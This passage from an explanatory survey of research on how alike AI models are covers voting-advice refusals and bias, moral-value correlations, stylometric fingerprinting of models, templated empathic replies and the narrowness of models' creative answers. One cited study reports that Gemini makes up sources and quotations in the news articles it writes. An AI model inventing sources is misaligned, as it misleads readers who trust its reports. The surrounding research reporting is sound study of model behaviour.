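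Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, so the model's tendency to choose Democrats when forced almost never appears as explicit advice in the app. The audit did find that, with memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The effect seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the project found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The results are preliminary and the shift is very small, but it means that a Democrat and a Republican can get differently slanted answers from the same model. Studies that query a model without user history miss this difference.

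Models from different companies differ in how readily they give voting advice, perhaps more than in the advice itself. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested models with requests for advice from voters who described their politics in various ways, and reports refusal rates from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models tended to refuse more often. Two assistants with the same leanings would affect an election very differently if one answered nearly everybody and the other nearly nobody.

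Refusal is also easy to get around. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Saproza (2026) had the same Gemini 3 Flash advise 6,022 German survey respondents on how to vote, using only their policy preferences and priorities. Following the advice would have brought most respondents' votes closer to their own views, and people with little formal education or interest in politics would have benefited most. An assistant can therefore help voters even if it is somewhat biased, since many people's votes don't match their policy preferences well to begin with.

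To look for bias, Saproza compared the advice with that of a standard matching formula. The formula adds up the distance between the voter and a party on each issue, gives more weight to issues the voter cares about, and picks the party with the smallest total. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about one and a half times as often as the formula did. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with roots in the socialist left.

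This result is surprising given the 2024 study in which Gemini was the most progressive of the American models. But here Gemini was matching other people's opinions to parties, and it could get this wrong without having any preference of its own, for instance by associating one strong view on migration too closely with one party. Saproza considers such biases extremely difficult to trace. This study tested only Gemini, so it doesn't show whether other companies' models neglect the same parties. If they do, a voter who asked three assistants for advice would get the same mistake from all of them, even if the assistants' own opinions differed.

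### Moral values and what a correlation can hide

Moral values are broader than party politics and include, for example, how much weight to give honesty, loyalty or obedience. One way to compare models is to have each rate a list of values and then correlate the ratings. A very high correlation may mean little, even though it can make the models look nearly identical.

Suppose two models, Heron and Marten, rate six values from 0 to 10. Both give kindness 9, honesty 9, fairness 8 and personal wealth 1. Heron gives loyalty 4 and obedience 3, while Marten gives loyalty 3 and obedience 4. The correlation between their ratings is 0.98, even though they disagree about whether loyalty matters more than obedience, the only comparison here where disagreement would be interesting. Most of the correlation comes from both ranking kindness above wealth, as nearly everyone would. The Swedish correlations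 may likewise arise because some propositions are easier to argue for than others.

Averaging pushes correlations up further. Imagine that each person's ratings consist of a part that everyone shares and a personal part that varies just as much. Two randomly chosen people will then have a correlation of about 0.5. But if one averages the ratings of 100 people, the personal parts mostly cancel out, and the correlation with the average of another 100 people is

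$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 0.99.$$

A correlation of 0.99 between the average person's answers and a model's average answers is compatible with a lot of disagreement between individuals. If two models also have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, that is not evidence that they are more like each other than like people. The high correlations may only mean that the answers of both people and models reflect which values are popular. The Swedish positions are averages over 77 texts, so two single texts from different models would agree less than the correlations in the table suggest.

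An analyst can remove the shared part by subtracting the average rating of each value before comparing the models. Buyl and colleagues did roughly this with their moral assessments of political figures when they compared languages and regions. Subtracting the average reveals differences that a raw correlation hides, but it can also exaggerate small ones. Some group must end up above average and another below, even if the original differences were tiny. With only two models the remainders are exact opposites, so any disagreement between Heron and Marten would produce a correlation of −1. Some of the apparent conflict between the research on political differences and the research on similarity may come from this choice, because subtracting the average is bound to show contrasts while leaving it in is likely to show similarity.

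Forced choices can also separate models that look alike on rating scales. For example, one could ask Heron and Marten whether to obey an order or stand by a friend. But like ballots, moral dilemmas magnify differences, so a model that slightly prefers loyalty could choose the friend every time. A sensible study would use both rating scales and forced choices, repeat the questions in different words, and ask people the same questions.

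The differences between models are easiest to judge by comparing them with differences between people. On a third legal gender, one of the questions that divided the models most, Grok was 1.3 points from the average of the other models. Three Swedish parties fully agreed and four fully disagreed, a gap of 4 points, or about three times as large. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a party gives one answer on a scale without a middle, while a model's position is an average over many texts.

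## Whether the models write alike

Two assistants can disagree about deportation and still write in the same style. Readers often complain that all chatbots sound the same, and embedding scores seem to support them. But a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories, can identify which model wrote a text almost every time. That is hard to explain if the models really write alike.

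### Telling the models apart

McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, applied stylometry to language models by treating each one as an author. They counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech, and trained a simple classifier on the counts. On one dataset it separated ChatGPT, Claude and human writers with an average F1 score of 0.91. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of an author's texts the classifier finds with how many of its attributions are right.)

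McGovern and colleagues called these small, steady differences in frequency "fingerprints". Models in the same family often shared one, as the Llama models with 13 billion and 65 billion weights did. The researchers also used the fingerprints to detect machine-written text. Their detector was not measurably worse when the subject changed, but it missed many more texts by models outside its training data.

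Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used a neural network instead of hand-picked counts. They sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 10,000 answers from each for training and another 1,000 for testing. Their classifier was a text encoder, like those used to measure embedding similarity, with a final layer added to give a probability for each of the five models. Training adjusted the network to raise the probability it gave to the model that had written each answer.

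The five models write differently enough that the classifier identified which one wrote a test answer 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It was less accurate with four sizes of Qwen2.5, picking the right one 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It could barely detect changes in how a single model samples its tokens, telling two settings apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

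To find out where the differences lie, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy on five models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
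| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the signal that identifies a model is in which words it uses and how often. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other models did. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

Sun and colleagues take the results for paraphrases and translations as evidence that the models also differ in meaning. This may overstate the difference, because a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, and may keep the layout. A one-paragraph summary removes most of this. Accuracy on summaries was still almost three times chance, so the models probably do differ in content, but much less than the figure for paraphrases suggests.

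A classifier trained without any of Grok's answers attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. But a classifier trained on both models' answers could tell Grok and ChatGPT apart 97.7% of the time. Grok therefore resembled ChatGPT more than it resembled the other models, though the two were still easy to tell apart.

### How stable the differences are

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company's style lasts from one release to the next. They trained the classifier of Sun and colleagues on text from old versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. On those versions, it identified the right family 99.6% of the time for familiar kinds of text and 95.0% for new kinds, such as patents. On newer versions, its accuracy fell to 72.0% for familiar kinds of text and 65.3% for new kinds.

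Some of that drop came from the classifier. Ko and colleagues built an alternative that learns to predict each family's text, then assigns a given text to the family that makes it most probable, while limiting how much any one token can count. It reached 84.3% on new versions and 74.3% when both things changed. Guessing would give 20%, so each family keeps a recognisable style across releases, but much of what identifies a model is specific to its version.

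Models keep distinct writing styles even when they are all given the same role. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had models assess political statements under identical instructions and removed the models' names. A small classifier still identified which model wrote each assessment, with an F1 score of 0.978 on statements not in its training data. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

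The strongest models can now tell which company's model wrote a text without any special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and op-eds from 34 models made by 11 companies. They asked other models to identify the source of each text without a list of candidates. On texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 97.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, but GPT-6.1 Sol did so only 58.8% of the time.

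The three successful models also explained their answers, and their descriptions of each company largely agreed:

- GPT hedges, points out gaps in the evidence and likes aphorisms.
- Claude treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly.
- Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés, and makes up sources and quotations in its news articles.

The three models had much less success with the other eight companies, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 35.1% of the time. Those companies' models may still have styles of their own, since the trained classifier of Sun and colleagues could recognise DeepSeek. The three models may know too little about the newer releases and guess a familiar name instead. But this can't fully explain the results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models whose texts they attributed to Claude at least 89% of the time. Desai and colleagues found that the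 three models explained those attributions by citing the same dry wit they cited for Claude's own texts. So a text that a detector attributes to Claude has Claude's style, but another model may have written it.

### Twenty-five measures of likeness

High accuracy shows that models differ, but not how much or in what ways. To measure the differences directly, Qiu and colleagues put 279 open-ended questions to 18 models, after removing any instructions about style or format, and collected at least 30 usable answers from each model to each question. They then compared pairs of answers on 25 measures, including meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and tone.

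For each measure they calculated three average distances. $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the distance between two answers by the same model to the same question, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between two models' answers to the same question, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole collection. They combined these into a score:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

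If asking a different model changes the answer no more than asking the same model again, $N$ is 1. If two models' answers to one question are as far apart as random answers, $N$ is 0. For embedding similarity, which they converted into a distance by subtracting it from 1,

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} = \frac{0.719}{0.794} \approx 0.905.$$

This is the highest score of the 25. One of the lowest is for the "opening template", a stock remark such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question" before the answer proper. Here the distance is the share of pairs in which one answer has such a remark and the other doesn't:

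$$N = \frac{0.357 - 0.324}{0.357 - 0.068} = \frac{0.033}{0.289} \approx 0.11.$$

In about 7% of pairs of answers by the same model, one answer opens this way and the other doesn't. For pairs by different models, the figure is about 32%. Other measures fall in between.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
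| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Mix of emotions | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 |
| Mix of parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| Whether it uses a list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared runs of words (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Whether it uses headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
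| Whether it opens with a stock remark | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Whether it closes with a stock remark | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The score of 0.905 for meaning is less impressive than it looks. Random pairs mostly answer different questions, so they are very far apart on any measure that depends on the topic, which raises $N$. If the random pairs had answered closely related questions and been only 0.3 apart, the same models would have scored 0.62. The raw distances give a more balanced picture, since different models' answers were 74% further apart in meaning than the same model's answers. Qiu and colleagues recognise that the random baseline suits some measures better than others and advise using $N$ only to rank the measures. The result for stock openings, that different models disagree nearly five times as often as one model disagrees with itself, doesn't depend on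 that baseline.

The sample also limits what the study can show about leading products. Fifteen of the 18 models are fairly small open models, three releases from each of five families, and the other three are lightweight versions. The largest models could be more alike than these, or less.

### What readers notice

Qiu and colleagues also checked the measures against human judgement. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers from 1 to 5, with three ratings for each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then meaning and form separately a day later. Both meaning and form influenced the overall ratings, but meaning had more influence.

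Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence correlated more strongly, at 0.606. In one pair, both answers defined a linear graph, but one definition was correct and the other described a closed loop. The embedding score was 0.852, but the raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

The raters often disagreed about meaning, so no measure could have matched their ratings of it very closely. They agreed much better about form, but their form ratings had a correlation of only 0.140 with embedding similarity, too weak to distinguish from zero with 90 pairs. A study that relies on embeddings alone can therefore show that models' answers have similar content, but not that people would find them written alike.

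Ratings of form depended mostly on length and layout, especially on whether both answers used lists. Stock openings and closings best help a classifier tell the models apart, but they had little effect on the ratings, so readers may hardly notice them.

### Habits that people don't share

Models may also seem alike because readers compare them with people. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined nine recent models for features of language known to slow readers down. All nine used rare word combinations more often than human writers did. They also more often gave a lifeless subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

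The human texts were film subtitles, posts from technical forums and student essays. Film dialogue is a poor match for a chatbot's answers, so Clark and colleagues also compared the models' sentences with versions translated into Japanese and back. The rare combinations were less common in the translated versions, which suggests that a plainer wording was available. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but sentences by small 2024 Llama models changed little when translated the same way, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

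These habits can change between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. Seven of the nine models also came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the study is better evidence of a recent trend than of something all language models share.

### The sympathy template

Models can also structure their replies the same way while using different words. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. They defined ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing the person's problem, validating their feelings, giving advice and asking questions. They then labelled each part of a reply with letters for the tactics it used, so a reply that validated, paraphrased and then advised would be VPA.

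They then searched for a pattern that would fit as many of the models' replies as possible, and as much of each reply as possible. The full version goes like this:

1. The reply may begin with an expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that".
2. It paraphrases the problem and validates the person's feelings, in any order and as often as it likes.
3. It may add another expression of feeling or some encouragement.
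4. It gives advice or information, or links them to the person's situation with more paraphrasing.
5. It turns back to comfort, which can include validation, encouragement or a more hopeful way to see the problem, and then to advice again. This can happen up to twice, or the reply can stop along the way.

For example, one model answered a person who got so angry at a video game that they harmed themselves. It said it was sorry, restated the problem, and said that feeling passionate about a hobby was understandable and that recognising the problem was an important first step. It then gave six numbered suggestions and ended by reassuring the person that it was okay to step back.

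Gueorguieva and colleagues first tested GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on 101 posts. The pattern fitted 83% to 90% of each model's replies, and it accounted for 85% to 92% of the content of those replies. It fitted only 40.3% of replies by paid writers with a background in psychology. The researchers had developed the pattern on these replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 posts with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. It fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

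The two human figures are far apart, so the size of the contrast clearly depends on which people the models are compared with. In 68.2% of the Reddit comments, users described something similar that had happened to them. The pattern doesn't include this, and the models never did it in the first test. The paid writers are the fairer comparison because they were also carrying out an assignment. Even compared with the paid writers, the models look very uniform, though they came from three different companies.

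Raters gave the three models in the first test average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human writers. Someone who reads only one reply can't tell that other people got replies with the same outline.

The repetition is easier to notice in a longer conversation. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ten tactics in 322 support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and in 50 conversations between people. The three models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns, while human supporters used all ten tactics at similar rates. The models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, and people in 42%.

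The probability that a model would repeat a tactic in its next turn was between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.27 for people. Part of this gap comes from the models' overuse of advice, because anything that appears in most turns will often appear twice in a row. But Zhan and colleagues found that the models were much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it than if they hadn't, whereas for people this made little difference. So overuse alone doesn't seem to explain the models' repetition. A standard score for similarity of meaning did not show this difference between models and people, at 0.86 for the models and 0.87 for people.

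These models are old, and newer ones may well ask more questions. The result still matters for measuring similarity, because it shows that answers can repeat the same moves without scoring any higher on an automatic measure of similarity.

### How both findings can be true

A classifier can tell two models apart by one stable difference, while a similarity score averages over many features. Suppose two assistants, Heron and Marten, are identical on 24 of 25 features, but Heron opens 95% of its answers by praising the user's question and Marten opens only 5% that way. A classifier that uses only the opening will name the right assistant 95% of the time. But averaging over all 25 features shrinks the 90-point gap to 3.6 points, which makes the two look almost the same.

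Many small differences can identify a model as reliably as one large one. If a classifier had 101 independent clues, such as how often each assistant uses a certain common word, and each clue pointed to the right author only 60% of the time, going with the majority would give the right answer about 98% of the time. This helps explain why Sun and colleagues could identify models from shuffled words. Human readers don't keep track of how often "the" appears, and few have studied 10,000 labelled answers from each model.

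The two findings also rest on different comparisons, since a classifier compares models with each other and a reader often compares them with people. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) made both comparisons with the same texts. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, worked out a writing prompt for each, and had five models, each from a different company, write stories from the prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, one of those five models, then scored every story on 304 features of plot, character and style.

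The models' stories formed a cluster apart from the human ones, and they tended to spell out their themes and keep to a single tidy plot. But each model also had its own habits, such as Claude's plots escalating little and GPT's often using gossip to move events along. A classifier could identify which of the six sources had written a story even with all the features of style removed. Its F1 score was 0.684, compared with about 0.17 for guessing, and rose to 0.773 when style was included.

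Russell and colleagues also found more variety among the human stories. Some extra variety is to be expected, because the human stories came from anthologies by many authors, while each model is in effect a single author. That difference doesn't as easily explain why five models from five companies ended up so close to each other.

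## Whether the models choose the same answer when many would do

Assistants with quite different writing habits may still come up with the same idea, so someone who asks three companies' assistants for a slogan, hoping to pick the best, may get the same idea from all three.

### The Hivemind study

The best-known evidence that models share ideas comes from Jiang and colleagues. They used GPT-4o to identify 26,070 real chatbot requests with no single right answer. More than half asked for creative writing, and about 15% asked for ideas. They then gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported on 25 of the models in detail.

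The researchers compared answers by embedding similarity and treated a score above 0.8 as strong repetition. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2, whereas one model's 50 answers to the same request averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. The developer's country made little difference. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, which is also Chinese, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

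Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The word "bold" came from the request, but most of the rest didn't. Two models also gave an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page, but both were Alibaba's, so this is weak evidence that different companies' models are alike.

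Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of the 25 models, and counted how many models had produced the 50 most similar answers. The average was about eight. It would have been one if each model had kept repeating an answer that no other model gave.

In the study's most quoted example, the researchers asked models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

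### What a score of 0.8 can show

Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether two answers that score 0.8 share an idea, using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had given them. They had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of 100 answers to each of 15 requests, then compared answers to the same request whose main ideas differed. The median score was 0.70, and 20% of the pairs scored above 0.8. When they instead grouped the answers to 50 requests by clustering the embeddings, pairs from different groups had a median score of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 even when their ideas differ, such as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

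Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But the 61.2% figure comes from pairs written by the same model, so it is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different models are alike. The lowest average between two models, 0.71, is about what one would expect from two different ideas.

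The count of eight models is also hard to interpret, because nobody has measured what it would be for 25 writers who think independently. The lowest possible count is 1. If answers did not depend on which model wrote them, 50 answers drawn from the pool would come from about 22 models.

For the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The figures total more than 100% because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Of the answers from Jiang and colleagues' 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The river is therefore the one dominant comparison, followed by a long tail of rarer ones that don't form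 a second cluster.

This correction makes the models look more alike on this topic, if anything. One way to see that is to calculate an effective number of answers,

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. Four equally common answers give $D = 4$. If one of the four takes 70% and the others 10% each, $D$ falls to about 2.6. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was 1.86, which is less than two equal clusters would give. Much of the long tail came from the lists. Of the 37 comparisons that the labelling found, 26 never appeared in an answer that offered just one.

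Time is also an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind argument. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 11 other topics, such as friendship and food, and found that answers about time were among the least varied by most of their measures. Across all 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labeller could classify, which is still high for a request with no right answer but well below 80%.

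### Counting words instead of comparing meanings

Parikh avoided encoders by asking questions that a single word can answer. For the census, Parikh put 96 of these questions (for example, "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.") to 105 models from more than 20 labs, asking each model every question eight times without a system prompt. This produced 78,348 usable answers. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then counted how often the same word came up.

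This avoids the objection to the Hivemind study, because "oak" and "maple" count as different answers however much they have in common. The answers are also too short for length or style to raise the score.

Even so, the models agreed a great deal. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. As well as "oak", these answers included "hammer", with 95% of the tools, and "Sahara", with 99% of the deserts. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The least concentrated category was virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. When Parikh asked the models just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The figure was 49% among the 87 models from the larger American, Chinese and business-focused labs and 28% among the other 18, so small or eccentric models don't account for the agreement.

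The models are also not just picking common words. Of the 122 words they picked, "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency in ordinary text. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 vegetables they named were carrots and only 4 were potatoes. The models chose their favourite answers 63% of the time, while a program that drew from the same answers in proportion to their frequency would choose those favourites 12% of the time on average.

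To compare individual models, Parikh calculated the surprisal of each answer $a$, which measures how unusual it is among the answers of all the other models:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave, and $V$ is the number of different answers seen, including the model's own. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

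Suppose the other models gave 124 answers in total: 111 oaks, 7 maples and 6 pines. In eight runs, an assistant called Marten answers "baobab" six times, "maple" once and "oak" once. Including baobab, there are four different trees, so $N + V = 124 + 4 = 128$. "Oak" scores $-\log_2(112/128) \approx 0.19$ bits, "maple" scores $-\log_2(8/128) = 4$ bits and "baobab" scores $-\log_2(1/128) = 7$ bits. Marten's average is $(6 \times 7 + 4 + 0.19)/8 \approx 5.8$ bits. An assistant that always answered "oak" would average about 0.2 bits.

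Across all categories, the actual averages ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The next highest was 3.68. The American frontier labs' models averaged 1.54 and the Chinese labs' models 1.59, so the national differences that appear in descriptions of dissidents are almost absent here.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, which voted for opposite parties in Convovo's study, scored 1.24 and 1.20. Grok gave the most common answer 73% of the time and GPT 70%. Even if they gave their other answers on different questions as far as possible, one answer from each would match at least 43% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because models tend to give other answers in the same categories, where the most common answer has less of a lead.

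A model can score high without being original. Some models consistently give unusual answers, as Claude Fable 5 does with gouda, but others just vary more from run to run. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 3.23 bits at the normal temperature and 2.03 when Parikh set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. Some unusual answers are also wrong. Parikh checked 22 answers that only Phi-4 had given and found that 15 were valid. Most of the other seven didn't fit the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

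Models also give more conventional answers when they reason first, writing out working that the user may not see. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 scored lower with it on. The average was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without.

### What one word leaves out

The one-word limit only partly explains the favourites. When Parikh dropped the limit and read the first answer each reply settled on, "oak" still made up 95% of answers. Categories of people were an exception, because a one-word limit favours people known by one name. Without it, the models' favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. The ranking of the models also changed a good deal, so the census is more reliable about the favourites than about which model is the most conventional.

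A more serious limitation is that a model could reasonably take "Name a tree" as a request for a typical tree. A model that answers "oak" for that reason could still come up with an unusual plot or business plan. The census also doesn't measure tone, structure or longer conversations, and it covers only English. An oak is a natural first example for an English speaker but perhaps not for a Thai speaker.

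Jiang and colleagues' Hivemind study used requests that people really make, but its measure does not separate topic from idea. Parikh's census does separate them, but it used requests that few people make. Schaeffer and colleagues' labels for the time metaphors fall in between, since they count ideas in full sentences. All three studies found that models have strong favourites, though how strong depends on the topic.

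### Asking for something different

Models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same second choice. Among the models Parikh tested, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", "Tesla" made up 95% of the inventor answers other than "Edison", and "mango" made up 77% of the fruit answers other than "apple".

Asking for an unusual answer has a similar result. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit". The number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". Two answers drawn at random would therefore match at least 0.44² + 0.34² ≈ 31% of the time. For an ordinary fruit, about 83% of the answers in the full census were "apple", which puts the figure at about 69%. The request therefore makes matches less common, but someone who asks three assistants for an unusual fruit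 still has a fair chance of getting "durian" more than once.

Jiang and colleagues had concluded that lasting solutions must come from training because one sampling method had failed. Schaeffer and colleagues found no good evidence that this method increases variety, and they tested the conclusion by rewording the prompt for metaphors. They tried five new prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery and another that told it to consider what most language models would write and do something else.

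All five prompts made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. With the two prompts just described, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labeller couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. It isn't clear whether those answers were original or just obscure. A simple change of prompt can therefore make the most common idea less dominant, but nobody rated the quality of the answers, so it's still unknown whether users get more good ideas.

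### How varied people are

To check whether people have equally strong favourites, Parikh used published surveys in which American students, around 2004, listed examples of various categories. Counting only each student's first answer, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of the students. Occupations were about even, with a third of both groups choosing "doctor". Countries were the clear exception, because 66% of the students named the United States, which the models named in 2 of 820 answers.

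Those averages pool all eight of each model's answers, but counting one answer per model gives much the same result. In the 14 categories with full data on the students, each group's favourite answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students', and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. The two groups had the same favourite in only 5 of the 14. So the models do more than exaggerate people's most common answers, because they also rarely give some popular ones. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but it accounted for only 3 of 828 model answers.

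The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave just one. Wording can also matter a lot. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the question asked for "a precious stone", so Parikh reran six categories with the survey's own wording. Students are also a fairly uniform group, so a sample of the whole population would probably have given even more varied answers.

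Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and models the same creativity tests. They mainly compared 102 people with seven models, each from a different company. In one test, participants listed unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In another, they wrote a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word, and in a third, they listed ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The researchers joined each participant's answers into one text and measured the distance between texts as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

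| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were more alike than the people on every test. A shared topic can't explain the gap, because both groups answered the same questions and the same encoder measured both. Shared phrasing can explain some of it, since counting only one-word uses cut the gap by about half, from 0.28 to 0.14. Telling the models to be as original as possible, and promising them $200 for the top score, raised the distance between their answers from 0.459 to 0.576, which was still well below the distance between people's answers.

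Wenger and Kenett also compared five of Meta's Llama models with one another. The distance between them was 0.441, and the distance between models from seven different companies on the same objects was 0.445. Using models from different companies therefore added almost no variety, although five models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, slightly more so on two of the tests and slightly less on the third. A person who consults one assistant may therefore get a good idea and notice nothing wrong, but when many people do the same, their ideas are less varied. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger advises anyone who wants an original concept to gather a diverse group of people instead of relying on AI. The results support that advice if the aim is a wide range of ideas, but less clearly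 if one good idea is enough.

Wenger and Kenett compared their participants' responses with data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were common, in case some participants had used one. The two sets were about equally varied. Dong and Yakura (2026) were stricter in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, ending the session of anyone who switched browser tabs twice.

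Dong and Yakura's study comes closest so far to the human comparison for metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues called for. They had 644 people write metaphors for four experiences, including a boring class and a messy room. Some worked alone and others had help from GPT-4o. The researchers then described each writer's background to GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5, and asked each model to answer as that person. They measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the rest.

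Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the most varied simulated group, with 75.3% of the diversity of the people who worked alone. All three models' groups were less varied than the most uniform human group, the people who had started from GPT-4o's suggestions. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a point, which GPT-4o mini passed only at a setting where about one word in seven was gibberish.

This is strong evidence that one model can't stand in for a crowd, even when it plays hundreds of different people. It is weaker evidence about how similar the models are to each other, because each simulated group came from a single model. Dong and Yakura didn't test whether a mixture of the three models would come closer to the human range.

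Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (*NoveltyBench*, 2025) also studied repetition within models, with a measure closer to what users care about. They trained a classifier on human judgements of whether someone who had seen one answer would gain anything from seeing another. It agreed with people on 79% of new pairs of answers. By this measure, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers in ten tries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8, while a very small Llama model gave 6.7. The researchers wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, although they all worked or studied at the same university. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since one person asked the same thing ten times might also repeat themselves, but it matches how people use models, because many users put similar requests to the same one.

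### The range of factual claims

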